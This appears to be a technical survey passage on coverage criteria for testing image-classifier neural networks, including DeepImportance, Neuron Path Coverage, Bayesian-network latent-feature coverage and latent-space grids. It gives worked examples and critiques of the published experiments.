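Surprise coverage, which Jinhan Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced in 2019, scores each input as a whole by comparing its activations in one or more layers with those from the training data (Xie, Li and colleagues, *NPC*, 2022). One version measures distance and another likelihood. The tester divides the range of possible scores into buckets, commonly 1,000, and coverage is the share of buckets that the tests reach. Because each input has only one score, two inputs that are equally surprising for unrelated reasons fall into the same bucket.

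### How DeepImportance works

None of these criteria considers whether a neuron affects the network's decision. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, address this with DeepImportance. The tester chooses one layer, usually the last hidden layer, and the method then has four steps:

1. Run LRP on every training input, add up each neuron's relevance over the whole training set, and keep the m neurons with the highest totals.
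2. Record the activations of each selected neuron on the training data and group them into clusters.
3. List every combination that takes one cluster from each selected neuron.
4. Assign each test to the combination whose cluster centres are closest to its activations. Coverage is the share of combinations that receive at least one test.

In the last hidden layer, apart from any bias, a neuron's relevance is simply its activation times its weight to the class output.

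For the second step, Gerasimou and colleagues use k-means, which places k centres so that the values lie as close as possible to their nearest centre. They try several values of k and keep the one with the highest silhouette score. For each activation, let A be its average distance to the other values in its cluster and B its average distance to the values in the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is

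s = (B − A) / max(A, B)

and the score is the average of s over all the values. It is close to 1 when the clusters are tight and far apart. The clusters are meant to reflect different features that the neuron responds to, whereas the equal sections of k-multisection coverage ignore how the activations are distributed.

### A small example

Suppose a layer has three neurons, p, q and r, with weights of 2, 1 and 0.25 to a single output. Six training inputs give these activations:

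| Neuron | Activations on the six inputs | Total activation | Total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0, 1, 0, 5, 6, 5 | 17 | 34 |
| q | 0, 0, 4, 4, 9, 9 | 26 | 26 |
| r | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 48 | 12 |

With m = 2, DeepImportance keeps p and q. Ranking by activation would have put r first.

For p, two clusters have a silhouette score of about 0.87 and the best split into three scores about 0.76, so the method keeps two clusters, with centres at about 0.3 and 5.3. For q, three clusters fit perfectly, with centres at 0, 4 and 9. There are therefore 2 × 3 = 6 combinations of clusters.

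Now suppose three tests give (p, q) activations of (0, 1), (5, 8) and (1, 9). They fall into the combinations low–0, high–9 and low–9, so coverage is 3/6, or 50%. No training input produced low–9, so the list can include combinations that are absent from the training data.

A fourth test with activations of (6, 50) would not increase coverage. Its value for q is far beyond any in the training data, but the nearest centre is still 9, and high–9 is already covered. Under boundary coverage, this test would have counted as new.

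### The cost of combinations

Each additional neuron multiplies the number of combinations by its number of clusters. In their experiments, Gerasimou and colleagues found between two and four clusters per neuron. They reported 64 to 486 combinations for m = 6, and 4,096 to 69,984 for m = 12. Using all 84 neurons in the last hidden layer of LeNet-5, with two clusters each, would have produced about 1.9 × 10²⁵ combinations.

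Each test covers exactly one combination, so 10,000 tests, however varied, can cover at most 14.3% of the 69,984 combinations. Full coverage would take at least 69,984 tests, almost as many as the 70,000 images in MNIST.

This makes the percentage hard to interpret without knowing m. With the same LeNet-4 network and standard test images, coverage was 58.8% of the combinations for six neurons and 26.9% for eight. Gerasimou and colleagues suggest a larger m for safety-critical systems, but they leave choosing it automatically to future work.

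The choice of layer matters as much. With four neurons per layer, the same LeNet-4 test images covered 33.9% of the combinations in the first convolutional layer, 81.6% in the second and 86.0% in the fully connected layer. Gerasimou and colleagues recommend the last hidden layer because it represents the most meaningful features. A standard such as "at least 80% coverage" would mean little unless it also specified the layer, the number of neurons and the clustering.

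### Evidence for DeepImportance

Gerasimou and colleagues first tested whether the selected neurons matter. They used LRP to find the most relevant pixels in each image and changed up to 10% of the pixels. They then measured the Euclidean distance between the selected neurons' activations before and after the change, and compared it with the distance for the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

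| Network | Task | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | Digits | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| LeNet-4 | Digits | 4.79 | 1.09 |
| LeNet-5 | Digits | 4.18 | 0.93 |
| 20-layer network | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 112.03 | 47.22 |
| Dave-2 | Steering a car | 2.83 | 1.16 |

The selected neurons' activations changed two to four and a half times as much as those of other neurons. However, the pixels and the neurons were chosen with the same relevance method. LRP gives high scores to pixels that feed high-scoring neurons, so changing those pixels should affect those neurons more than others. Relevance scores also favour very active neurons, whose activations can drop more than those of neurons that are often off.

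A fairer test would choose the pixels by another method. It would also include the ablation check from the previous section, since a neuron's activation can change a lot without affecting the network's decision.

In the second test, Gerasimou and colleagues checked whether coverage responds more to meaningful changes than to arbitrary ones. They made two altered copies of each test set, one with noise added to the most relevant 2% of pixels and the other with noise added to the same number of random pixels. They then added each copy to the original tests and measured coverage with m = 6.

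| Network | Original tests | With random pixels altered | With relevant pixels altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 34.6% | 38.0% | 38.8% |
| LeNet-4 | 58.8% | 64.2% | 65.8% |
| LeNet-5 | 47.0% | 51.1% | 52.1% |
| 20-layer network | 29.4% | 37.9% | 39.0% |
| Dave-2 | 19.1% | 26.0% | 28.5% |

This comparison controls for the size of the suite, and altering the relevant pixels gave higher coverage than random noise on every network. For most of the other criteria tested, random noise gave higher coverage on every network except LeNet-1. The advantage of altering the relevant pixels is also small. On LeNet-4, random noise accounts for 5.4 of the 7 points gained, and the remaining 1.6 points are less than the standard deviation of 2.7 points between runs. The experiment again used LRP to choose the relevant pixels, so the result may partly reflect the shared method.

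The third test added adversarial images. The table compares the criterion's results on LeNet-5 with those of other criteria. The noisy images are a useful control because the networks still classified 97.4% of them correctly on average. The fast gradient attack is the small-step method from the background section.

| Criterion | Original | With noisy images | With fast gradient attack | With Carlini–Wagner attack |
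|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepImportance, m = 6 | 47.0% | 48.1% | 51.6% | 49.8% |
| Neuron coverage | 75.3% | 75.3% | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| k-multisection, k = 1,000 | 69.2% | 71.5% | 79.6% | 70.6% |
| Strong activation | 13.8% | 13.8% | 71.3% | 13.8% |
| Top-3 | 88.8% | 88.8% | 89.1% | 88.8% |
| Surprise, distance version | 54.9% | 57.3% | 83.5% | 61.2% |

Unlike neuron coverage, top-3 coverage and k-multisection coverage, DeepImportance rose more with either attack than with noise. The increases were modest, though, at 4.6 and 2.8 points for the attacks against 1.1 for harmless noise, so a tester who saw coverage rise by two points could not tell whether the new images had exposed faults.

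Strong activation coverage rose sharply under the fast gradient attack but did not change under Carlini–Wagner. The sharp rise may not be typical, since coverage rose only from 14.9% to 16.4% when Ma and colleagues applied the fast gradient attack to their own LeNet-5. The difference is probably due to the strength of the attack, which makes adversarial images unreliable for comparing criteria across papers.

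The likelihood version of surprise coverage fell from 13.8% to 10.8% on LeNet-5 when the noisy images were added to the suite. Adding tests cannot lower coverage if the list of buckets is fixed, so either the buckets changed or there is an error.

### Neuron Path Coverage

DeepImportance analyzes a single layer and uses the same list of neurons for every class, so it can leave out neurons that matter for only one class. Xie and colleagues designed Neuron Path Coverage to follow the decision through all the layers and to treat each class separately.

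The method first finds a critical decision path for every training input. LRP gives each neuron a relevance score. In each layer, the method selects neurons in decreasing order of positive relevance until their total relevance exceeds a share α of the output. The selected neurons across all layers form the path, which can contain many neurons per layer.

For the input (3, 1) in the worked network, the output is 9, and h₁ and h₂ have relevances of 8 and 1. With α = 0.7, the summed relevance must exceed 6.3, so the path contains only h₁. With α = 0.9, it must exceed 8.1, so the path contains both. For (3, −3), the path contains only h₂ for both values of α. The two inputs have the same output, but with α = 0.7 their paths have no neuron in common.

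A large training set has too many paths to compare with every test, so Xie and colleagues merge similar ones:

1. Group the training inputs by the class the network predicts.
2. Write each path as a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each neuron on the path, and use k-means to sort the paths of each class into a few clusters.
3. For each cluster, calculate the share of paths that include each neuron, and keep the neurons whose share exceeds a second threshold, β.

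The remaining neurons form an abstract path. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a class might have one abstract path for dogs with white coats and another for dogs with long ears.

#### Two ways to measure coverage

Structure-based coverage asks how similar a test's path is to each abstract path for its predicted class. For each layer, the similarity is the number of neurons in both paths divided by the number in either. If the abstract path contains neurons A, B, C and D in some layer, and the test's path contains B, C and E, the similarity is 2/5, or 0.4. The tester divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal buckets, and each test covers the buckets that its similarities fall into:

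coverage = buckets reached / (classes × clusters per class × layers × buckets per layer)

Ten classes, four clusters, five layers and 200 buckets give 40,000 requirements. One test can meet up to 20 of them, one for each layer of each abstract path in its class. This list is much easier to manage than a list of combinations, because an extra layer adds requirements instead of multiplying them.

Activation-based coverage also takes into account how strongly the neurons respond. For each cluster, it finds the training input whose path is most similar to the test input's. It then measures the distance between the two inputs' activations along the abstract path and sorts the distances into buckets, up to a maximum that the tester sets.

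Many of the structure-based requirements may be impossible to meet. A layer of ten neurons allows only 33 different similarity values, including 0 and 1, so most of its 200 buckets will stay empty whatever the tests are. The buckets for very low similarity are also odd targets, because filling them requires the network to label an image "dog", for example, while using almost none of the neurons it normally uses for dogs. Such a label may well be wrong, so the image is worth finding, but a network that never behaved this way would get low coverage as a result.

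#### Do the paths matter?

Xie and colleagues tested the paths by ablation, which gives better evidence than measuring how much neuron activations change. They set all the neurons on an input's path to zero and checked whether the predicted class changed, then did the same with all the neurons off the path. The table shows the results for the settings they chose.

| Network | Average share of neurons on path | Predictions changed, path removed | Predictions changed, rest removed |
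|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network, digits | 12.8% | 95.8% | 1.9% |
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 20.9% | 100% | 0% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 17.9% | 100% | 0.1% |
| AlexNet, house numbers | 23.0% | 100% | 2.1% |
| VGG16, ten ImageNet classes | 41.1% | 99.3% | 12.5% |

For the CIFAR-10 version of VGG16, removing an average of 82% of the neurons in each layer had almost no effect on the predicted class. The results in the middle column are less surprising, because the path consists of the neurons that contribute most to the class. In the last hidden layer, where relevance is activation times weight, removing neurons that supply over 90% of a class's output must sharply reduce that output.

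On the digit network, paths in the same cluster had an average similarity of 0.708. Paths from different clusters of the same class averaged only 0.381, about the same as the 0.391 for paths from different classes. The network can apparently recognise the same digit in ways that share few neurons, which is a good reason to test each of them. On the ImageNet classes, however, clustering made no difference, with a similarity of 0.546 within clusters and 0.549 within whole classes.

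#### Does coverage rise with errors and variety?

To see whether coverage responds to errors, Xie and colleagues took suites of 1,000 correctly classified images and replaced between 1% and 10% of the images with misclassified ones. Keeping the suite size fixed removes the main flaw in the DeepGauge comparison. Coverage under both path criteria generally rose with the share of errors, and more steadily than under DeepImportance, which the team reimplemented with 12 neurons.

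They rescaled each criterion's changes by the difference between its largest and smallest change, so the curves show whether coverage rose but not by how much. An increase of a tenth of a point could look the same as an increase of ten points.

They also compared coverage with how evenly the network's predictions were spread over the classes. On suites of 500 images, the average correlation was 0.871 for structure-based coverage and 0.227 for DeepImportance. Part of this advantage arises because structure-based coverage has a separate set of buckets for each class. In a ten-class network, a suite whose images all receive the same label can therefore reach at most a tenth of the buckets, a limit that DeepImportance does not have. A tester who only wants a balanced suite could count the predicted labels directly.

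The extra detail makes coverage slower to compute. For 1,000 tests on the CIFAR-10 version of VGG16, structure-based coverage took 91 seconds and activation-based coverage took 136 seconds, while DeepImportance took 2.8 seconds. These times exclude the one-off analysis of the training set.

Xie and colleagues say their method is limited mainly to classifiers because LRP does not support networks that predict a quantity. But Gerasimou and colleagues applied LRP to Dave-2, which predicts a steering angle, so the obstacle may lie more in the grouping by class. Recurrent networks are harder to handle because the number of steps varies with the length of the sequence.

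### What each criterion supplies

The table shows how far each criterion supplies the four pieces that input scores lack.

| Criterion | Hidden-unit scores | Combined over inputs by | Requirements | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | None | – | Neurons | Activation exceeds a threshold |
| k-multisection | None | – | Sections of each neuron's range | Activation falls in the section |
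| Top-k | None | – | Neurons | Neuron is among the k most active in its layer |
| Sign-sign | None | – | Pairs of neurons in adjacent layers | Both switch between two tests, and no other neuron in the earlier layer does |
| Surprise | None (scores whole inputs) | – | Buckets of surprise | Score falls in the bucket |
| DeepImportance | LRP | Sum over the training set | Combinations of activation clusters | Nearest cluster centres |
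| Neuron Path Coverage | LRP | Clusters of paths within each class | Buckets of similarity or distance | Value falls in the bucket |

The counting criteria supply only two of the four parts, the list and the rule. DeepImportance and Neuron Path Coverage supply all four, but their settings can change the result considerably. Neuron Path Coverage handles this problem better, because Xie and colleagues choose α, β and the number of clusters by ablation. They look for small paths whose removal changes the prediction, where removing the other neurons has little effect. DeepImportance has no equivalent check on m.

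DeepImportance also sums signed relevance, so a neuron that supports some decisions and opposes others may be left out because its scores cancel. Neuron Path Coverage avoids this cancellation by selecting neurons separately for each input, but it ignores neurons with negative relevance, so a neuron that counts against "dog" is never on a dog path. Neither criterion requires a check that the network's answer was right before a test counts towards coverage.

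Ji and colleagues added a causality-aware criterion in 2023.

All of these lists treat the neuron as the basic unit, which causes problems when neurons carry overlapping information. Suppose two important neurons always rise and fall together, and each has a low and a high cluster. DeepImportance would list four combinations, but no input could produce low–high or high–low, so coverage could never exceed 50%. With ten such neurons, only two of the 1,024 combinations would be reachable. A single latent feature measuring their shared activity would have only two requirements, and tests could meet both.

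## Building a criterion from latent features

*Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues, 2021) builds a coverage criterion from latent features instead of neurons. The method extracts a few latent features from each layer the tester selects, cuts each feature into intervals, and models how the intervals in one layer depend on those in the layer before. The tests must then reach the intervals and exercise the dependencies.

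### Extracting features and cutting them into intervals

The method runs the training data through the network, records the sum at each neuron in a layer before the ReLU is applied, and then looks for directions in these values. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions of greatest variation, each at right angles to the ones before. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible, and these need not be at right angles. Berthier and colleagues use only linear methods such as these because they later use a solver to produce inputs with particular feature values.

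A latent feature can take any value, so the method divides its range into intervals that a tester can count. The intervals can have equal widths or contain equal numbers of training inputs. A third option is to estimate the density of the training values and divide the range where it is low. The tester can also add an open-ended interval at each end for values outside the training range, much as DeepGauge's boundary coverage does.

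The worked network, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) and y = 2h₁ + h₂, shows what this keeps and what it loses. Suppose the four inputs from the earlier relevance table are the training data. PCA's first direction gives the latent feature

L = −0.29 × (first sum − 3) + 0.96 × (second sum − 0.75)

which accounts for 98.5% of the variation in the two sums. With three intervals of equal width, the cuts fall at −0.9 and 3.9.

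| Input | Sums at h₁ and h₂ | L | Interval | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4, 1 | −0.1 | Middle | 9 |
| (2, 2) | 4, −2 | −2.9 | Low | 8 |
| (1, 3) | 4, −5 | −5.8 | Low | 8 |
| (3, −3) | 0, 9 | 8.8 | High | 9 |
| New test (6, 1) | 7, 4 | 1.9 | Middle | 18 |

The new test raises the first sum well above its training maximum of 4, and the output doubles. But L is 1.9, in an interval that (3, 1) already covers, so the test adds no coverage. PCA picks directions by how much the training data varies along them, whether or not they affect the output. Here L ranges from −5.8 to 8.8 on the training inputs, while the output stays between 8 and 9.

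A second latent feature would have shown that the test input is unusual, because the input's value in PCA's second direction is 4.8, while the training inputs range only from −0.7 to 1.0. A tester can keep both directions when a layer has two neurons, but keeping only three in a layer with thousands of neurons leaves many directions in which an unusual input can go unnoticed.

### Linking the layers with a Bayesian network

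A Bayesian network is a set of variables with arrows between them and a table of probabilities for each variable. Here the variables are the latent features, and arrows run from every feature in one selected layer to every feature in the next. The table for a feature in the first selected layer lists how often each interval occurs. The table for a later feature lists these frequencies given each combination of intervals in the previous selected layer.

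*A Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks Using Bayesian Network* (Alshareef, 2023) gives an example with three features per layer and three intervals per feature. When all three features in one layer are in their first interval, the first feature of the next layer falls in its three intervals with probabilities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.68. The features in the earlier layer have 27 possible combinations of intervals, so this one feature needs a table of 81 entries.

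The tables grow quickly as intervals are added. With ten intervals instead of three, the same feature would need 10,000 entries. Alshareef and colleagues therefore extracted only three features per layer in their experiments, with five or ten intervals each. They fitted the tables to 20,000 training images. With ten intervals, each combination of intervals in the previous layer has an average of 20 images, so the estimates for individual entries are rough.

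### Two measures of coverage

To measure coverage, the tester keeps the features and intervals but fills the tables from the test suite. An interval is covered if its probability is at least ε, a small number the tester chooses. Feature coverage is the share of a feature's intervals that the tests cover, averaged over all features.

Feature-dependence coverage does the same for the entries in the conditional tables. Entries for an interval that the tests hardly ever reach count as covered, so the same gap does not lower both scores. Berthier and colleagues give an example with four features in the later layers, two intervals per feature and two features per layer. Each table has eight entries. If two tables are complete and the other two have one empty entry each, coverage is

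(1 + 1 + 7/8 + 7/8) / 4 = 15/16, or about 94%

Feature coverage in the same example is 100%. Every interval occurs somewhere in the test suite, and only certain combinations are missing.

Because these definitions use frequencies, adding a test can lower coverage. Suppose ε is 0.01 and one test in a suite of 100 reaches a certain interval, so the interval is covered. If the tester adds another test that falls elsewhere, the frequency drops to 1 in 101 and the interval is no longer covered. A tester can avoid this by setting ε below one divided by the size of the suite, and then any single test is enough to cover an interval.

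A harder problem with the dependence score is that many table entries may be zero for a good reason. If the features in one layer fully determined those in the next, each combination would always lead to the same interval. With three intervals per feature, only a third of the entries could be above zero. As long as every interval occurred, coverage would stay at 33% however good the tests were. The probability is also undefined for a combination that no test produces, because it would be zero divided by zero, so the software has to fill in a value.

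Berthier and colleagues describe dependence coverage as the counterpart of MC/DC, but it requires tests to cover every combination, which MC/DC was meant to avoid. It does not test whether one feature can change another on its own.

### Generating inputs for uncovered intervals

A low score is more useful if it leads to new tests. Berthier and colleagues extended a tool called DeepConcolic, which alternates between running the network on real inputs and solving equations for new ones. The name "concolic" combines "concrete" and "symbolic". For feature coverage, the tool works as follows:

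1. Pick an interval whose probability is below ε.
2. Pick the existing test whose feature value is closest to that interval.
3. Write the network, up to the layer in question, as a set of linear constraints, and add the constraint that the feature value must fall in the interval.
4. Ask a solver for the input that meets these constraints with the smallest change to the chosen test, where the size of a change is the largest change to any one pixel.
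5. Run the new input through the network and keep it if it is close enough to the original for the original label to apply. If the network gives it a different label, it is an adversarial example.
6. Update the probabilities and start again.

Suppose the worked network has been tested only on (3, 1), where L is −0.1, and the target is the high interval, which starts at 3.9. Raising x₁ and lowering x₂ both increase L. The smallest change that reaches the target moves each by 1.39, giving the input (4.39, −0.39).

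In a deeper layer, the solution often misses the target interval. Berthier and colleagues attribute this to the information lost in reducing a layer to a few features, but the constraints they print for a ReLU seem a likelier cause. These constraints require a neuron's output to be at least its sum and at least 0, without requiring it to equal either, so the solver can choose activations that the real network would never produce. With exact constraints, the solution would always hit the interval, because the feature value is an exact linear function of the sums.

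They keep new inputs that miss the target but land closer to it, since these can be starting points for later attempts. They also tried holding the other latent features in the layer at their original values. This brought the results closer to the targets but barely helped in a network with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch.

The tool was tested on small MNIST networks. Each run started from 10, 100 or 1,000 correctly classified images and allowed up to 100 attempts. In 360 runs aimed at feature coverage, between 10% and 60% of attempts produced a new test. The number of new tests was not correlated with coverage, which rose in steps and often stalled. PCA and ICA did equally well.

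Most of the adversarial examples came from runs with open intervals at the ends of each feature's range, which suggests that values outside the training range are worth testing. However, as with Sun and colleagues' solver, the search for small changes may produce some of these errors regardless of the coverage targets.

### Weighting the features

Feature coverage treats all latent features as equally important. Alshareef and colleagues estimate their importance from the Bayesian network:

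1. Fit the Bayesian network to the training data and look up the probability of each training input's set of intervals.
2. Pick one latent feature. For every input, move that feature to a neighbouring interval, at random if there are two.
3. Look up the probabilities of the altered sets in the same Bayesian network.
4. Measure the distance between the two lists of probabilities. A larger distance means a more important feature.

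For example, suppose feature A is low for 70% of inputs, and feature B in the next layer is low 90% of the time when A is low and 20% of the time when A is high. An input with both features low has a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Shifting A to high while leaving B low gives a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A feature has a large distance if shifting it gives common inputs a low probability.

The 2022 paper turns the distances into weights with a softmax, dividing e^d for each feature by the sum of e^d over all features. It lists the distances for an MNIST network with six latent features, two from each of three layers, so equal weights would each be 0.167. The table shows the weights for two distance measures. The correlation distance is one minus the correlation between the two lists, and the L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between them. In each feature's name, the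 first number is the layer and the second is the feature's index within that layer, starting from 0.

| Feature | Correlation distance | Softmax weight | Linear weight | L1 distance | Softmax weight | Linear weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.142 | 0.141 | 0.079 | 150 | 0.000 | 0.085 |
| (1, 1) | 0.448 | 0.192 | 0.248 | 340 | 0.000 | 0.193 |
| (2, 0) | 0.332 | 0.171 | 0.184 | 325 | 0.000 | 0.184 |
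| (2, 1) | 0.395 | 0.182 | 0.219 | 360 | 1.000 | 0.204 |
| (3, 0) | 0.170 | 0.145 | 0.094 | 276 | 0.000 | 0.156 |
| (3, 1) | 0.318 | 0.169 | 0.176 | 315 | 0.000 | 0.178 |

With the correlation distance, the softmax produces weights between 0.141 and 0.192, which are not far from equal even though the largest distance is three times the smallest. With the L1 distance, feature (2, 1) gets practically all the weight. Its distance is 20 more than that of (1, 1), which makes its weight e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as large.

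The softmax is the problem, because its output depends on the units of the distance. The paper also lists the mean absolute error, which is the L1 distance divided by the number of probabilities (about 600,000). The two measures contain the same information, but a softmax over the mean absolute error gives every feature a value of 0.167.

*Weight-based Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks* (Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues, 2023) replaced the softmax with a linear rule that divides each distance by the sum of the distances. This removes the dependence on units, so L1 and the mean absolute error agree. The choice of distance still matters, since the top feature in the table is (1, 1) by correlation and (2, 1) by L1.

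Alshareef's thesis lists weights for a larger MNIST network with nine latent features. If the features were weighted equally, each weight would be 0.111. The listed weights range from 0.099 to 0.117 with the L1 distance and from 0.080 to 0.154 with the correlation distance, and the two distances again rank different features first. With weights this close together, a weighted score will usually be near the unweighted one.

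### Do the weights reflect the network's decisions?

The weighting procedure edits a record of intervals and looks up the result in a table, without running the neural network on a changed input. In another experiment, Alshareef and colleagues shifted one feature in the record and refitted all the tables. Shifting a feature in the first layer changed the tables for the second layer but not those for the third. This surprised them, but it follows from the method, because the third layer's tables depend only on the recorded intervals of the second and third layers, which the shift left unchanged. In the real network, a change in the first layer would usually carry through to the third.

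A feature can therefore get a high weight without affecting any decision. Suppose one latent feature follows the brightness of the background, and a feature in the next layer closely follows that first feature. Shifting the first feature would make common inputs look very rare, as in the example of A and B, even if the network ignored brightness when choosing a label.

The 2022 paper shows that the latent features respond to adversarial attacks. Alshareef and colleagues applied six attacks to 10,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using networks with 99.4% accuracy on MNIST and 81.0% on CIFAR-10. They then compared the Bayesian network's probabilities for the clean and attacked images. The distances they highlight showed a shift for every attack, except the Carlini–Wagner attacks in some cases. The result depended on how they cut the intervals but hardly on the extraction method.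 This supports using the Bayesian network to detect unusual inputs, but it does not test whether the features with the highest weights matter most.

#### Adding a prediction node

In her thesis, Alshareef links the latent features to decisions by adding a node for the class label at the end of the Bayesian network. The 2022 paper had not made this link. The node's table records how often each label occurs for each combination of intervals. To classify an image, the software finds the image's intervals and picks the most probable label.

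She compared this classifier with the original networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes.

| Classifier | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 97.78% | 60.45% | 89.03% | 45.13% |
| Bayesian network, 3 features per layer | 82.91% | 56.70% | 71.49% | 44.34% |
| Bayesian network, 4 features per layer | 91.66% | 61.53% | 78.16% | 46.65% |
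| Bayesian network, 5 features per layer | 97.67% | 63.83% | 87.98% | 47.89% |

Five features per layer come close to the accuracy of the whole network, a good result for such a small model. Using only three lowers accuracy by about 15 points on MNIST and 18 on Fashion-MNIST, so the three-feature versions in the other experiments probably left out a lot of information.

But models with similar accuracy can make different decisions. The neural network and the five-feature model each get about 2% of MNIST images wrong. If they were wrong on different images, they would disagree on about 4.6% of them. On Fashion-MNIST, they could disagree on as many as 23%.

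This is more of a concern because Alshareef fits the prediction node's table to the true labels of the training images, not the labels that the network gives them. If a network classified most huskies as wolves, the node would still learn to predict "husky". The node shows which latent features help to predict the correct label, but a tester also needs to know which ones lead the network to a wrong label. Fitting the table to the network's own outputs would solve this with almost no extra work.

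The thesis then derives new weights from the prediction node by shifting one feature at a time, as before, and counting the test images whose predicted label changes. This is a better definition of importance because it is based on changes in a decision, although the Bayesian network still makes that decision.

It also depends on how the node connects to the rest. In one version, only the features of the deepest selected layer feed into it. Once all the intervals are known, the label depends on those features alone, so shifting a feature in an earlier layer can never change the label, and the earlier features would all get a weight of zero.

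In the other version, every feature feeds into the node, which makes the table too large for the training data to fill. Nine features with five intervals each have about 1.95 million combinations, and MNIST has only 60,000 training images.

A direct check on the neural network would be to move a layer's activations along one latent direction, run the remaining layers, and count how often the label changes. This is the ablation check from the section on hidden-unit scores, and it needs no Bayesian network.

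### Weighted coverage

The 2023 paper uses the linear weights to define weighted versions of both coverage scores, in which each feature's share of covered intervals or table entries counts in proportion to its weight. The paper's example of weighted dependence coverage has two features per layer and three intervals per feature, so each conditional table has 27 entries. An entry counts as covered if its probability is at least 0.01.

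Features in the first layer have no conditional tables, so the weights of the other four features have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Their original weights add up to 0.8687, so the weight of feature (3, 0), for example, changes from 0.1730 to 0.1730 / 0.8687 = 0.199.

| Feature | Rescaled weight | Entries covered | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.227 | 26 of 27 | 0.2190 |
| (2, 1) | 0.263 | 26 of 27 | 0.2532 |
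| (3, 0) | 0.199 | 26 of 27 | 0.1917 |
| (3, 1) | 0.310 | 25 of 27 | 0.2875 |
| **Total** | **1** | **103 of 108** | **0.9514** |

Without weights, the score would be 103/108, or 0.9537. The weighted score is slightly lower because the feature with the most gaps also has the largest weight.

The tool now also uses the weights to generate tests, picking the uncovered interval with the highest weight first. This makes sense when there is time for only a few tests, provided the weights are right. In this version, a new input counts towards coverage only if the network still gives it the original label, a check on the network's answer that DeepImportance lacks.

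#### What the experiments found

Alshareef and colleagues ran the weighted and unweighted criteria on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with 89% and 81% accuracy. They extracted two to five features from each of three layers and allowed up to 100 attempts per run. Only two of the 256 runs with the unweighted criteria reached 100% coverage.

Many runs started at exactly 33.3% coverage, and most of these never improved. The paper does not explain the figure, but one of its settings uses a single interval for the whole training range. An open interval on each side brings the total to three, and ordinary images fall in the middle one. In that setting, coverage starts at a third and rises only when a test falls outside the training range.

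The paper concludes that the weighted metrics achieve higher coverage than the originals. Its most detailed evidence comes from two runs on the Fashion-MNIST network, with three features per layer and ten starting images.

| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage before generating any tests | 80.95% | 84.09% |
| Coverage afterwards | 84.13% | 89.64% |
| New intervals reached | 2 | 3 |
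| New tests | 25 | 27 |
| Adversarial examples | 1 | 3 |

The weighted run finished 5.5 points ahead, but it was already 3.1 points ahead before the tool generated any tests. A suite's score goes up when the features it covers well get more weight, even if the tests stay the same.

A fair comparison scores both final suites in the same way. The unweighted percentages are consistent with a list of 63 intervals, seven for each of nine features, and the unweighted run went from 51 covered intervals to 53. If the weighted run started from the same images, it ended with 54. Unweighted coverage would then be 85.7% for the weighted run and 84.1% for the unweighted run, a difference of one interval.

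The paper describes the three intervals in the weighted run as high-weight. Their weights were 0.0237, 0.0159 and 0.0159, and the average interval weight is 1/63, or about 0.0159, so only the first was above average. Finding three adversarial examples instead of one is more relevant, but a single pair of runs could easily differ that much by chance.

The paper also reports a marked improvement in the scores that combine feature and dependence coverage. The unweighted score multiplies the two, while the weighted score can either multiply or average them for each feature. Averaging almost always gives a higher score. For example, the product of 0.8 and 0.9 is 0.72, but their average is 0.85. If the experiments used the average, part of the improvement comes from the change in formula.

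To show that weighting improves testing, researchers would need to give both methods the same starting images and the same number of tests, then count the distinct faults each finds.

### Coverage of a generative model's latent space

Latent features can also come from a separate model that has learned what the inputs look like. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl use a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a picture into a few numbers, and its decoder turns such numbers back into a picture, much as ThirdEye's autoencoder compresses and rebuilds heatmaps. Training also keeps the numbers close to a chosen distribution, usually a bell curve.

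Their criterion, manifold combination coverage, divides each of the d numbers into k ranges that contain equal shares of the training data, creating a grid of kᵈ cells. Coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one test. In a small example with d = 2 and k = 10, 45 pictures of handwritten digits covered 34 of the 100 cells. The researchers had deliberately left out the digits 2 and 6. When they ran the decoder on empty cells, some of the pictures were 2s and 6s, which showed them what the suite lacked. An empty interval of a PCA feature does not yield such a picture, though DeepConcolic can search for an input that reaches it.

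The grid has the same size problem as DeepImportance. The main experiments split each of seven numbers into five or six ranges, which gives 78,125 or 279,936 cells. A suite of 10,000 tests can cover at most 12.8% of the smaller grid.

The grid also contains no information about the network under test. The tester can therefore keep the same grid when developers retrain the network, whereas the Liverpool method has to extract its features again. But the same tests give the same coverage for two networks that have learned completely different things. If one of them relies on long hair to recognise nurses, the grid does not mark hair as more important than any other detail.

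Byun and colleagues used several criteria to select up to 10,000 tests from a large pool, adding a test only if it raised coverage. They compared these criteria with random selection and with choosing the inputs the network was least certain about. The table shows the share of tests that revealed failures, as a range over three networks. The Udacity task is to predict a car's steering angle.

| Data | Random | Latent-space coverage | Least certain first |
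|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.0–11.5% | 7.1–7.7% | 31.0–41.0% |
| Udacity | 16.0–17.4% | 30.9–65.0% | 55.7–78.3% |

On CIFAR-10, latent-space coverage did about as well as random selection. The MNIST figures may be low partly because suites stopped growing before they reached 10,000 tests. In Udacity, unlike the other tasks, the test pictures came from different driving conditions than the training data. A criterion that favours unfamiliar inputs has an advantage there, because the network is likely to get those wrong.

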